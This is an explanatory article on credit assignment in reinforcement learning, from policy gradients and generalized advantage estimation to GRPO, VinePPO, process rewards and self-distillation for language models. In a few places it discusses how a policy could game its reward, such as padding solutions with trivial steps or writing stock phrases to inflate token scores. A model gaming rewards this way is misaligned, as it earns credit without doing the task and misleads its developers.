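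The true gradient is 0.25 for the deciding logit and zero for the rest. The cosine of the angle between the update and this gradient is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. All 1,000 entries of the update are the same size and only one is useful, so the cosine is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Averaging N episodes leaves the useful entry at 0.25 and shrinks the others by a factor of about √N, so the cosine becomes about 1/√(1 + 999/N).

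| Episodes averaged | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 |

If the software had the true advantage of each action, it would use ±0.5 for the deciding action and zero for the other 999. A single episode would then give a cosine of 1.

Equal credit works on average because the policy picks its actions at random. If a choice doesn't matter, the reward is unrelated to the option picked, so, like a baseline, it adds nothing to the average update. This is like a randomized trial that tests 1,000 treatments at once. Comparing the rewards of episodes that had option A at choice 17 with those that had option B shows the effect of that choice, however much else varied. The comparison requires no knowledge of the task to be built into the software.

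In this example the noise doesn't slow learning. The irrelevant logits wander without affecting the reward, and the deciding logit improves as fast as it would with perfect credit. A real network is different because its choices share weights. In the extreme case, a single weight feeds all 1,000 logits equally, so its update is the sum of the 1,000 entries. That sum has the right sign in 50% of episodes, the wrong sign in 47.5%, and is zero in the remaining 2.5%.

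In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, Jang (2026) examines how this noise grows with episode length. The variance of the update is the sum of one variance term for each of the T actions and two covariance terms for each pair. If every pair had a positive covariance, the variance could grow as T². This growth depends only on the length of the sequence, and Jang corrects an earlier suggestion, made on a podcast, that it came from treating each token as a separate action.

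For a reward of 0 or 1, however, the variance of the update grows at most linearly with T, as in the 1,000-choice example, unless the gradients of individual actions also grow. This rules out the quadratic worst case. Each action's gradient averages to zero over the policy's draws, whatever came before the action, so the gradients of different actions are uncorrelated. The average squared length of their sum therefore grows only in proportion to T, and multiplying the sum by 0 or 1 can't make it longer.

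Even so, averaging is an inefficient way to find the deciding choice. There are 2,000 possibilities, since any of the 1,000 choices could be the one that matters and either option could be the good one. Each episode rules out about half of the wrong possibilities. A learner that kept track of which ones had been ruled out would have about one wrong possibility left after 11 episodes and almost certainly none after 20. Policy gradients need about 4,300 episodes to reach a cosine of 0.9. The comparison favors elimination, which relies on knowing that exactly one choice matters, but it shows that the rewards can contain much more information about credit than a simple average extracts.

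### Which rewards to count

When rewards arrive throughout an episode, the software can reduce the noise by crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it. This introduces no bias because an action can't affect earlier rewards. Jang explains that including those earlier rewards only makes credit assignment harder. If each of the 1,000 choices earned its own reward of 0 or 1, the total reward would have a variance of 250, while the sum of the rewards that follow an action would have a variance of about 125 on average.

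When the only reward comes at the end, every action precedes it, so the adjustment changes nothing. Jang thinks language models would benefit greatly from rewards for individual tokens if developers knew how to define them. In practice, whether an answer is valid or a program passes its tests usually depends on the whole response.

Discounting goes further and gives later rewards less weight. It assumes that actions have most of their effect soon. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, treat the discount γ as a way to reduce noise, even when the real aim is to maximize the undiscounted total. To describe what this costs, they define a response function:

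χ(l) = E[r_(t+l) | s_t, a_t] − E[r_(t+l) | s_t]

E stands for an average over the policy's behaviour. χ(l) measures how much knowing the action changes the expected reward l steps later. The discounted advantage is the sum of γ^l χ(l) over all the steps that follow. If an action's effects fade within about 1/(1 − γ) steps, discounting removes noise and loses little. If they last longer, discounting also removes the later effects, and no amount of data can recover them.

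Suppose the software multiplies the advantage in the 1,000-choice example by 0.99 for each step between the action and the end of the episode. If the last choice decides the reward, the cosine from one episode rises from 0.03 to 0.14, because most of the irrelevant choices get very little credit. If the first choice decides the reward, it gets about 1/23,000 as much credit as the last one, and the cosine falls to about 0.000006.

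A post on the blog EFavDB describes an experiment with this kind of delay. In the first phase of an episode, the policy could pick up a key, which earned no immediate reward. In the second phase, it could open gifts for immediate rewards. In the third, it earned 5 points for reaching a goal, or 20 if it had the key. The discount factor was 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps. As the middle phase grew longer, up to 200 steps, a standard method with a critic levelled off at around 5 points, so it was reaching the goal without the key.

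The same method also did badly when the gifts varied widely in value, even with a shorter delay. The gifts came after the key, so counting only later rewards still included them in the credit for picking up the key. The post's remedy was to train a second network to identify important actions and to add distant rewards directly to those actions. With this addition, the policy increasingly learned to pick up the key.

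### Learning from changes in a prediction

A critic offers a way to credit an action before the final reward arrives. If the critic predicts a 40% chance of winning before a move and 80% after it, the move probably deserves credit, whatever happens later. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, introduced a class of methods based on this idea. Conventional methods compared each prediction with the final outcome, whereas Sutton's compared successive predictions with each other. The difference, known as the temporal-difference error, is

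δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

where V is the critic's prediction. After the last action there is no next situation, so the second term is zero.

An accurate critic would solve the 1,000-choice problem. Its prediction would stay at 0.5 until the deciding choice, then jump to 1 or 0 and stay there. The temporal-difference errors would equal the true advantages, ±0.5 at that choice and zero at every other. But the critic would first have to learn which choice matters from the same rewards. The description of the situation would also have to include the option picked there, or the critic would have no basis for changing its prediction.

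The critic itself can learn from the temporal-difference error. After each step, it moves its prediction for the previous situation slightly towards the reward plus its prediction for the next situation. This one-step method makes learning less noisy, because a prediction averages over many earlier episodes. But the critic is then learning from its own predictions, which may be wrong.

Eligibility traces let a reward change the predictions for situations further back in time. The software keeps a number for each situation, its trace, which rises when the policy visits the situation and then shrinks at every step by a factor of γλ, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Each temporal-difference error updates all the earlier predictions in proportion to their traces. If λ is 0, only the latest prediction changes, while at 1 the error reaches every earlier situation,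 reduced only by the discount. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* describe the same idea in terms of the critic's target, which is an average of targets computed one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with geometrically shrinking weights. Traces assume that recent situations deserve more of the credit, which is often true, but those situations did not necessarily cause the reward.

### Generalized advantage estimation

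Schulman and colleagues applied this averaging to the advantages of the policy's actions. Their method, generalized advantage estimation or GAE, computes

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …

If λ is 0, the advantage is the single error δ_t. If λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the discounted return minus V(s_t), so the critic is only a baseline.

Consider an episode of four actions with no discount and a single reward of 1 at the end. Before each action, the critic predicts a reward of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. The four temporal-difference errors are

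0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1
0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4
0.8 − 0.8 = 0
1 − 0.8 = +0.2

For λ = 0.5, we can work backwards from the fourth advantage, which is 0.2. The third is 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the second is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the first is −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.125.

| Action | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
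| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The critic rates the first action as a slight mistake, so that action gets blame when λ = 0. With λ = 1, it gets almost as much credit as the strong second action because the episode ended well.

The smallest λ looks best here only if the critic's predictions are accurate. Suppose an untrained critic predicts 0.5 in all four situations. The errors are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, so with λ = 0 the last action gets all the credit, regardless of what the others contributed. With λ = 1, every action gets 0.5, as it would with a constant baseline of 0.5. With λ = 0.95, the four actions get 0.43, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.50, in order.

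A high λ makes the advantage estimate noisier by including the luck of everything that happens later, while a low λ biases it with the critic's mistakes. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful, because more episodes will average out noise, but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy however much data there is. They also note that a discount below 1 introduces bias even if the critic is perfect, while a λ below 1 does so only if the critic is wrong.

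Intermediate values of γ and λ usually did best in the experiments. For balancing a pole on a cart, the best results came from γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, they came from γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. The robot learned a stable gait after 1,000 rounds of training, equivalent to 5.8 days of continuous movement. A λ of 0 introduced too much bias. However, for a robot learning to stand up, λ values of 0.96 and 1 gave about the same results, so the benefit of a λ below 1 depends on the task.

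These settings also limit how far back credit reaches. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, each error's weight falls by about 6% for every step between it and the action, so errors more than about 17 steps later count for little. Credit for an action with a more distant effect depends on the critic's value estimates reflecting that effect within those steps.

### How slowly a reward travels back

A one-step critic learns slowly about delayed rewards because each prediction learns only from the next one. Suppose every episode passes through the same four situations and ends with a reward of 1. All the predictions start at zero, and each update moves a prediction a tenth of the way to its target. The first episode raises only the fourth prediction, to 0.1. The second episode raises the third prediction to 0.01, the third episode raises the second prediction to 0.001, and the fourth episode raises the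 first prediction to 0.0001. The first prediction takes 37 episodes to reach 0.5. With 1,000 situations, it would take about 10,000 episodes.

An eligibility trace with λ = 1 would raise all four predictions to 0.1 after one episode, and the first would pass 0.5 after seven episodes. With λ = 0.9, the first prediction would still reach 0.073 after one episode, but over 1,000 steps the trace would shrink to almost zero.

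This chain is an easy case, because every episode visits the same situations. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) reports a proof that the number of updates a temporal-difference method needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay. The paper's method tries to remove the delay by dividing the final reward among the actions that caused it.

RUDDER trains an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, to predict the final return at every step of a complete episode. The change in its prediction after an action becomes that action's new reward. If it made the same predictions as the critic in the four-step example, the new rewards would equal the temporal-difference errors of −0.1, 0.4, 0 and 0.2. But a one-step critic's earlier predictions improve only after its later ones do, whereas the LSTM learns every prediction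 from the actual return from the start. Its memory also lets it keep a prediction unchanged until something important happens. A network without memory has to estimate the return afresh in each situation, and its errors can look like changes that an action caused.

RUDDER adds a final correction to the redistributed rewards so that they sum to the original return in each episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies therefore stay the same, even if the redistribution is inaccurate. A poor redistribution can still slow learning by introducing misleading rewards.

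On three artificial tasks, RUDDER learned significantly faster than every method it was compared with. In one, only the first two of 20 moves mattered. The right pair lost 50 points immediately but gained 150 at the end, while any other pair gained 50 immediately and nothing later. On the other two tasks, RUDDER's lead over a method with eligibility traces grew exponentially with the delay before the reward. But the researchers designed these tasks to expose the weaknesses of the alternatives.

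Arjona-Medina and colleagues also added RUDDER to PPO and tested it on 52 Atari video games. It learned faster on average in 32 of them and had higher final scores in 29. The second result could easily be due to chance, since tossing a coin for each game would often give a split as uneven as 29 to 23. The gains were clearer in four games they chose for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. They acknowledge that the LSTM takes extra time to train and struggles with very long sequences, and that RUDDER may not help if rewards aren't delayed.

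Later methods divide the return in simpler ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several, including one that learns a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return. Another, called IRCR, goes back to giving every step an equal share of the return.

### Asking the question backwards

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) objected in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that existing methods use time as a stand-in for relevance and learn only about the actions the policy took. They proposed working out how likely each action was, given the outcome that followed, whereas a critic predicts what will follow from an action.

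Call this hindsight probability h(a | s, z), where z is the return, and compare it with the policy's original probability π(a | s). If an action had no effect on the return, knowing the return reveals nothing about whether the policy took the action, so the two probabilities are equal. If the action made the return more likely, the hindsight probability is higher. The credit for an action followed by return z is

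(1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, z)) × z

For example, a policy picks A or B with equal probability. A earns a reward of 1 in 90% of the episodes where the policy picks it, and B in 30%, so the overall success rate is 60%. The policy picked A in 75% of the successes and B in 25%. When A succeeds, its credit is 1 − 0.5/0.75, or +0.33. When B succeeds, its credit is 1 − 0.5/0.25, or −1, which is negative because A was more likely to succeed. Failures earn a reward of 0, so neither action gets credit for them. The average credit is 0.9 × 0.33 = +0.3 for A and 0.3 × −1 = −0.3 for B, which are the true advantages.

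An irrelevant choice in the same episode has a hindsight probability equal to its probability under the policy, so it gets exactly zero credit every time. In the 1,000-choice example, accurate hindsight probabilities would remove all the noise from the other 999. Another version of the method conditions on the situations the policy later reached and can update every action, including those the policy didn't take.

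The difficulty is learning the hindsight probabilities. A network can learn them by supervised learning, with the policy's action as the label. But after 100 successes, an irrelevant choice may have been A in 55 of them by chance. The estimated hindsight probability is then 0.55, and choosing A gets a credit of 0.09 when it should get none. The method has moved the noise from the policy's update to the estimate of the hindsight probability. It saves data only if the network can generalize from one situation to another or reuse old episodes.

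*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) listed as open questions how to learn these probabilities efficiently from limited data and how to add a critic's baseline. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also discusses practical difficulties in estimating the ratio. The EFavDB post notes that the original experiments used simple tables in a few toy environments, so they were weak evidence that the method would work with deep networks.

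### One advantage for every token

Some training methods for language models again give every token in a response equal credit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, contrasts PPO, which uses GAE to estimate an advantage for each token, with GRPO, which estimates one advantage for the whole response. In terms of GAE, GRPO sets γ and λ to 1 and replaces the critic's prediction, which changes from token to token, with the average reward for the prompt.

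Dropping the critic saves memory and computation and avoids the critic's errors. The reward also applies to the first of 3,000 tokens as directly as to the last, without passing back through a chain of predictions. GRPO doesn't depend on whether a critic can learn useful predictions for text.

GRPO does not distinguish between the tokens of a response when it assigns credit. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) blame this for noisy gradients and inefficient learning.

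Most tokens in a response are nearly certain, so they add much less noise than even choices would. For a choice between two options, the squared gradient of the log-probability averages p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one option. This is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 if one option has a probability of 0.99. A 3,000-token response with 300 even choices and 2,700 that are 99% certain therefore produces about as much noise as 407 even choices. With a single deciding choice, the cosine from one response would be about 0.05, compared with 0.02 if all 3,000 choices were even.

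Comparing responses to the same prompt also removes some noise. If all eight responses in a group begin with the same sentence, the policy took the same actions in the same situations up to that point. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the updates for that sentence cancel exactly if every token has equal weight. Equal credit therefore doesn't reinforce an opening that the right and wrong answers share. After the responses diverge, the situations differ and the updates cancel only approximately.

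There is fairly direct evidence that equal credit hurts training when a response earns several rewards, for example one for its format and another for its answer. The usual method adds the advantages from all the rewards and gives every token the sum. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that most of a token's credit then comes from rewards unrelated to it, and that this share grows with the number of rewards. Its method, MRTPO, computes the same advantage for each reward as an existing method but directs it towards the relevant tokens. This is the only difference between the two methods, so comparing them is a cleaner test than most. MRTPO had the best average results on all three tasks and all six models. On a task that required database queries, one model's responses also became 40% shorter, because reasoning that didn't affect the query got less credit.

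Shen and colleagues also found that methods with a separate signal for each token substantially outperformed GRPO on science questions. But those methods used a copy of the model that had been given the correct answer, so they had more information as well as finer credit. The comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Equal credit is probably a bigger problem in longer episodes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls it a crude approximation that works for shorter episodes. A response to a school mathematics problem may have about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from a competition for strong high-school students. Episodes can be longer still when a model works as an agent, using tools and reading their results. In one software engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64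 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an episode fails because of one wrong tool call on the third turn, GRPO gives the same penalty to that call and to dozens of correct actions after it.

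## Attempts to assign credit more finely

To penalize the wrong tool call more than the correct ones, the software has to estimate how much each action changed the chance of success. It can sample more attempts, train a network to judge unfinished work, or give the model extra information and measure how its predictions change. All of these use computation that could have gone to more ordinary episodes, so a fair test compares them with a well-tuned GRPO run that uses the same amount of computation. The estimates may also contain errors that the policy learns to exploit, which increases its credit without improving its pass rate.

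### Trying again from the middle

PPO already has a critic for this purpose. The 2025 paper that introduced the VinePPO method found that, on reasoning problems, PPO's critic often misjudged unfinished solutions and ranked candidate next steps barely better than chance.

VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. After each step of a solution, the software has the model generate several new continuations of the text so far and checks their final answers. The fraction that are correct estimates the pass rate from that point. A step's advantage is the change in this fraction from before the step to after it.

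In the counting problem from the first section, suppose 12 of 16 continuations succeed once the model has found the 333 multiples of 3 and the 200 multiples of 5. After it adds them to get 533, only 8 of 16 succeed. After it notices the double counting, 15 of 16 succeed. The addition gets an advantage of −0.25 and the correction gets +0.44, whereas GRPO would give both steps the same positive advantage.

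These estimates are noisy but not consistently biased, and the policy can't raise them by sounding persuasive, because the checker scores every continuation. With a pass rate near one half, an estimate from 16 continuations has a typical error of 0.125. The difference between two such estimates has a typical error of 0.18, so the −0.25 could be largely chance. A response with 20 steps would need 320 continuations, which take as much compute as about 160 full responses if the continuations average half the length of a full response. With the same compute, GRPO could sample eight responses to each of 20 more problems.

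In its developers' tests, VinePPO's updates generally took longer than those of the methods it was compared with, but it exceeded their best accuracy in fewer updates and less total time. It also scored higher on test problems than the other methods did at the same training accuracy. These results may not hold against other methods or in other settings.

Another option, which needs less computation, is to reuse the responses that GRPO samples anyway. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2026) arranges a group's responses in a tree that branches wherever their texts diverge. The value of a branch is the average reward of the responses that pass through it. Suppose four of eight responses begin by listing numbers and one of them succeeds, while the other four begin by counting multiples and three succeed. The group's average reward is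 0.5, and the two branches have values of 0.25 and 0.75. If a response counts multiples but still fails, its opening gets +0.25 and the rest gets −0.75, whereas GRPO would penalize the whole response.

This needs no extra sampling, and Tran and colleagues report higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO in similar running time, for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. But once a response diverges from all the others, its branch contains a single outcome, and every later token again gets equal credit. Responses sampled at random may diverge within a sentence or two, so most of their tokens would get equal credit.

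Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SSVPO*, use the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each member of a team with the average of what that member adds over the different orders in which the team could assemble. The method treats the steps of a solution as the members and rearranges them into alternative chains to measure what each contributes. Li and colleagues report better results than GRPO and VinePPO across seven benchmarks, with accuracy gains of up to 11.6% and up to 18.1% fewer tokens. However, a rearranged solution may use a result before deriving it, and a step's credit could then depend on how well the model handles steps that are out of order.

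### Scoring each step

Process rewards come from work on mathematics by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023. A process reward model is a network that reads a partial solution and scores its latest step. Once trained, it can score a new response without sampling any continuations. However, Shen and colleagues note that training one requires either step-by-step labels or a very large number of sampled continuations.

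How the software uses the scores determines how easily the policy can exploit them. Suppose each step gets a score between 0 and 1 and the software adds the scores up. A solution with five good steps at 0.9 each gets a total of 4.5, while one that pads the same argument to ten trivial but true steps at 0.95 each gets 9.5. Padding becomes the best strategy even if the reward model makes no mistakes.

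Crediting each step with the change in the predicted chance of success removes this incentive, because a trivial step leaves the prediction unchanged. Errors in the prediction can still give credit to the wrong steps. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5, and the policy writes a confident but mistaken step that lowers it to 0.2. The step's confidence leads the reward model to raise its prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, so the mistaken step receives +0.4. When the answer turns out to be wrong, the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0, and the last step receives −0.9.

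The software could instead credit each step with all the changes that follow it. The mistaken step would then get 0.4 − 0.9, or −0.5. But this is the same as setting λ to 1 in generalized advantage estimation. It turns the reward model into an ordinary baseline, so the credit is no finer than before.

DeepSeek trained its 2025 reasoning model, R1, with GRPO and a reward for the final answer, which according to Zhang produced a model capable of extended reasoning. R1's success weakened the argument that strong reasoning requires rewards for individual steps, although good step rewards might have produced the same ability sooner. Zhang also argues that the scores of critics, process reward models and judges remain proxies unless someone calibrates them against what happens after the action. One way to do this is to sample continuations, as VinePPO does, and sampling them for a small test set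 takes far less compute than sampling them throughout training.

A critic might evaluate an unfinished response more accurately if it were given the answer. *Le Critique* (2026) trains a critic on information that the policy doesn't get. The policy is still trained on the same reward, and if the critic fits the returns perfectly, the gradient stays unbiased even when λ is below 1. But the critic can't use comments on the finished response, because they depend on the action being assessed, and a valid baseline must not depend on that action.

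### Unequal weights for tokens

Another approach keeps GRPO's single advantage for each response but multiplies it by a different weight for each token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) argues that training should concentrate on high-entropy tokens, where the model is unsure what to write next, because this minority drives effective reinforcement learning for reasoning.

In the previous section's example of 3,000 tokens, 300 were even choices and the model was 99% certain of each of the other 2,700. The 300 choices account for about 74% of the noise in the update, so a rule that ignores the other tokens removes only about a quarter of it. If one of the 300 decides the outcome, the cosine with the true gradient rises from 0.050 to 0.058. The gain is small because the rule still trains on all 300, since a token's uncertainty doesn't indicate whether a different token would have changed the outcome.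 If the decisive token is an arithmetic slip that the model was 99% sure of, training with this rule never corrects it.

A weight based on entropy depends only on the situation, so within each situation it changes the size of the average update but not its direction. Weights that depend on the sampled token or on the rest of the response can also change the direction, so they can bias training as well as make it less noisy.

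The signal used to weight tokens may also fail because of how the model is trained. Lafuente-Mercado argues that with LoRA, which trains a small addition to a frozen model, a token's entropy mostly reflects the original model's uncertainty. Another common signal, the change in a token's probability since training began, may be so small everywhere that scaling it produces nearly equal weights or a few spurious peaks. These effects of LoRA may explain some reports that unequal weights don't help. His alternative, ARCA, weights each token by how much the LoRA addition changes the network's internal activity at that token. In seven runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, ARCA avoided both nearly equal weights and spurious peaks, but it was competitive with the methods he compared it to rather than clearly more accurate.

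#### A separate weighting for each reward

MRTPO, the method in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, uses information the checkers already have to identify which tokens are relevant to each reward. Suppose a model writes a database query that runs but returns the wrong rows because it contains ">=" instead of ">". One checker rewards the format, another rewards the query for running, and a third penalizes the wrong result. MRTPO shows the model its own response twice, once with the information from all three checkers in the prompt and once without the third checker's reference query. It then compares the model's predictions at each token and treats tokens with a large difference as relevant to the third reward. In this case, the difference falls mostly on ">=".

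The weight of token t for reward k is

w = (1 − β) + β × q_(k,t) / (average of q_k over the response)

where q is the measured difference and β is 0.5. A token of average relevance has a weight of 1, a token with twice the average relevance has 1.5, and an irrelevant token keeps 0.5. The weights average 1, so each reward's total credit stays the same and only its distribution changes.

The ablations test whether this distribution causes the gain. The table gives a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six sets of database questions. GDPO is the equal-credit method that MRTPO builds on.

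| How the tokens share the credit | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Equally (GDPO) | 71.6 |
| By relevance, with the weights shuffled among the tokens | 71.0 |
| By relevance, with one weighting for all rewards together | 72.6 |
| By relevance, with a separate weighting for each reward | 73.2 |

Shuffling the weights among the tokens removes the gain, which is strong evidence that their positions matter. Any token-weighting method could use this control. A direct check also supports the relevance scores. When a prompt required the response to end with a particular phrase, the phrase made up about 4% of the tokens but received about 40% of the measured difference.

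The additional passes through the model make each training step 10% to 20% longer. On the database task, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with MRTPO passed GDPO's final accuracy after 60 of 100 steps. Those 60 steps would take about as long as 66 to 72 GDPO steps, so MRTPO was still faster. Its advantage is largest when a response earns many rewards. On prompts with five to thirteen constraints, MRTPO gained 2.4 and 3.2 points over GDPO on a test with unfamiliar constraints. In tool calling, which had only two rewards, it finished close to GDPO but learned the required format much sooner, producing it in 97% of test cases after ten steps, compared with 2% for GDPO.

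MRTPO gives the policy little new to exploit, because the checkers still determine whether each reward's advantage is positive or negative. The method doesn't work for a limit on length, which doesn't depend on particular tokens, and it hasn't been tested with rewards from a language model acting as a judge.

#### Slopes from a reward model

When the score comes from a reward model, the software can estimate how that score would change with each token. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a straight-through estimator to do this. The reward model scores the text that the policy actually wrote, but the backward pass treats the reward model's input as if it changed smoothly with the policy's probabilities. This gives an approximate slope of the score for every logit, even though the tokens were drawn at random.

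Hu and colleagues use these slopes only to weight GRPO's updates. They compute the change that GRPO would make at each token and use the slopes to predict how much it would raise the score. Tokens with a larger predicted gain get a larger weight, within a limit, but the direction of each token's update stays the same. The method needs one backward pass through the reward model, which has to share the policy's vocabulary.

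With the same number of responses and the same training settings, the method beat GRPO on all four measures in each of four set-ups, using models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. One measure was the training reward model's own score, which would also rise if the policy learned to exploit that model's errors. The other three did not rely on that score, so exploitation is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The slopes are still a weak guide in principle, because a slope describes only the effect of a small change, and replacing one word with another is a jump.

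### A target for every token

A weight on a token changes how strongly the software raises or lowers that token's probability. A richer signal would specify what the probabilities should have been. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, gets target probabilities from search. Before each move, it explores possible continuations, guided by its network, and counts how often the search chose each candidate move. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards those frequencies.

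In the three-action example, the network's probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose a search spends 10%, 10% and 80% of its visits on the three actions. The update to the logits is the difference:

(−0.565, −0.145, 0.710)

Like a label, this points towards action 3 every time. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network learns from a stronger version of itself. But each target takes many runs of the network, and the search can try out moves only because the rules of the game are exact. Text has far more possible actions at each position and no comparable rule for judging a half-finished argument.

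#### A stronger model as the teacher

In distillation, the targets come from another model. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a version in which the student writes its own responses and a stronger teacher scores every token. The advantage of a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If both give it 0.9, the advantage is zero.

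In one example, the student treated a question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan as arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began each wrong line of thought but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the text before it. This scoring is close to what a human marker would do, and it needed only one pass through the teacher.

On-policy distillation appears to need much less computation than reinforcement learning or supervised training. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the developers of the Qwen3 models for a student that initially scored 55.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In its own replication, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a similar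 student's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It estimates that supervised training on the teacher's responses would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach the same score, although it had to extrapolate the figure for supervised training.

These comparisons leave out the resources used to train the teacher. The teacher in the replication had been trained with reinforcement learning, so distillation passed on abilities that rewards had helped to produce. Developers who already have a strong model can save a great deal by training smaller ones this way, but the method can't replace reinforcement learning for the strongest model, which has no better teacher.

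Thinking Machines calls the signal "unhackable", because a student can get a low penalty only by writing text that has a high probability under the teacher. The signal doesn't measure whether the teacher is right, so a student that scores perfectly would copy the teacher's mistakes. The method also scores each token separately. A token that leads to trouble a hundred tokens later is penalised only if the teacher gave it a low probability when the student wrote it.

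#### The same model with a hint

If no stronger model is available, a model can act as its own teacher when the software adds privileged information to its prompt. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) uses this term for anything available in training but not at test time, such as a reference solution or an account of an earlier failure.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, apply the idea to error messages. In their method, SDPO, the model writes a program, the software runs it, and the resulting message goes into the prompt. The model then reads its original program again, without writing a new one. The advantage of a possible token is

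log( probability with the feedback / probability without it )

In one example, the task was to return all the numbers from 1 to n. The model's program included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of the mistaken tokens from 0.9 to 0.1. Their advantage is then −2.2, while tokens whose probability doesn't change get zero. SDPO also gives advantages to likely tokens that the model could have written but didn't. It can learn from an error message before any attempt has succeeded, when GRPO has nothing to learn from.

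On programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many responses. In another set of tests, the only feedback was a correct response from the same group, if there was one. Each method in those tests had five hours on the same hardware, with settings chosen for the best result at the end of that time.

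| Task | Qwen3-8B: GRPO | Qwen3-8B: SDPO | Olmo3-7B: GRPO | Olmo3-7B: SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

The results at equal training time are mixed. SDPO leads by 3.3 points on average, but GRPO scores higher in three of the ten comparisons. Without the Olmo3 chemistry result, SDPO's average lead is about one point. Its advantage was often clearer after one hour, so SDPO may speed up learning more than it improves the final result.

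#### What the hint actually measures

Shen and colleagues showed that this kind of token score equals the change in the log probability of the feedback when the token is added to the response, provided the model's predictions with and without the feedback are consistent with a single probability distribution. For example, if the feedback is "passed" and a token raises the predicted chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.8, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. Training does not guarantee that the predictions are consistent in this way.

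Even if the scores do predict success, the high-scoring words may not have caused it. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a response to a programming problem earned high scores almost everywhere, including on "import" and stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently". Such phrases may accompany success on any problem, and a policy could raise its scores by writing more of them.

Their correction, CREDIT, also runs the model on the same response and feedback paired with an unrelated problem. If a token is just as likely with the unrelated problem, its score probably has little to do with the original one, so CREDIT subtracts a fraction of the token's log-probability under the unrelated problem. This takes one more pass through the model. CREDIT did best overall across two model families. It improved most where SDPO was weak and largely matched SDPO elsewhere, which suggests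 that generic phrases account for only part of the trouble.

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, tested whether the scores were higher on average in correct responses to mathematics problems than in wrong ones. For each response, another language model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but incorrect one. A token's score was the difference between its log-probabilities given the two explanations. True advantages would always average higher in correct responses, because they add up to the reward minus the original pass rate, which is positive for every success and negative for every failure.

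For gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, a randomly chosen correct response outscored a randomly chosen wrong one only 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Adding the scores to GRPO reduced accuracy from 64.2% with outcome rewards alone to between 24.2% and 33.9%, depending on which of five methods was used. The most uncertain tenth of the tokens received 57% to 71% of the token-level credit, although the scores were least informative for those tokens.

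The scores remained unreliable when Nguyen and colleagues used explanations written for other responses to the same problem. This tested one suspected cause, that each explanation described the response it was used to judge. For example, an explanation that warns against dividing by 4 refers to a particular mistake, so the score may measure whether the response and the explanation are about the same thing.

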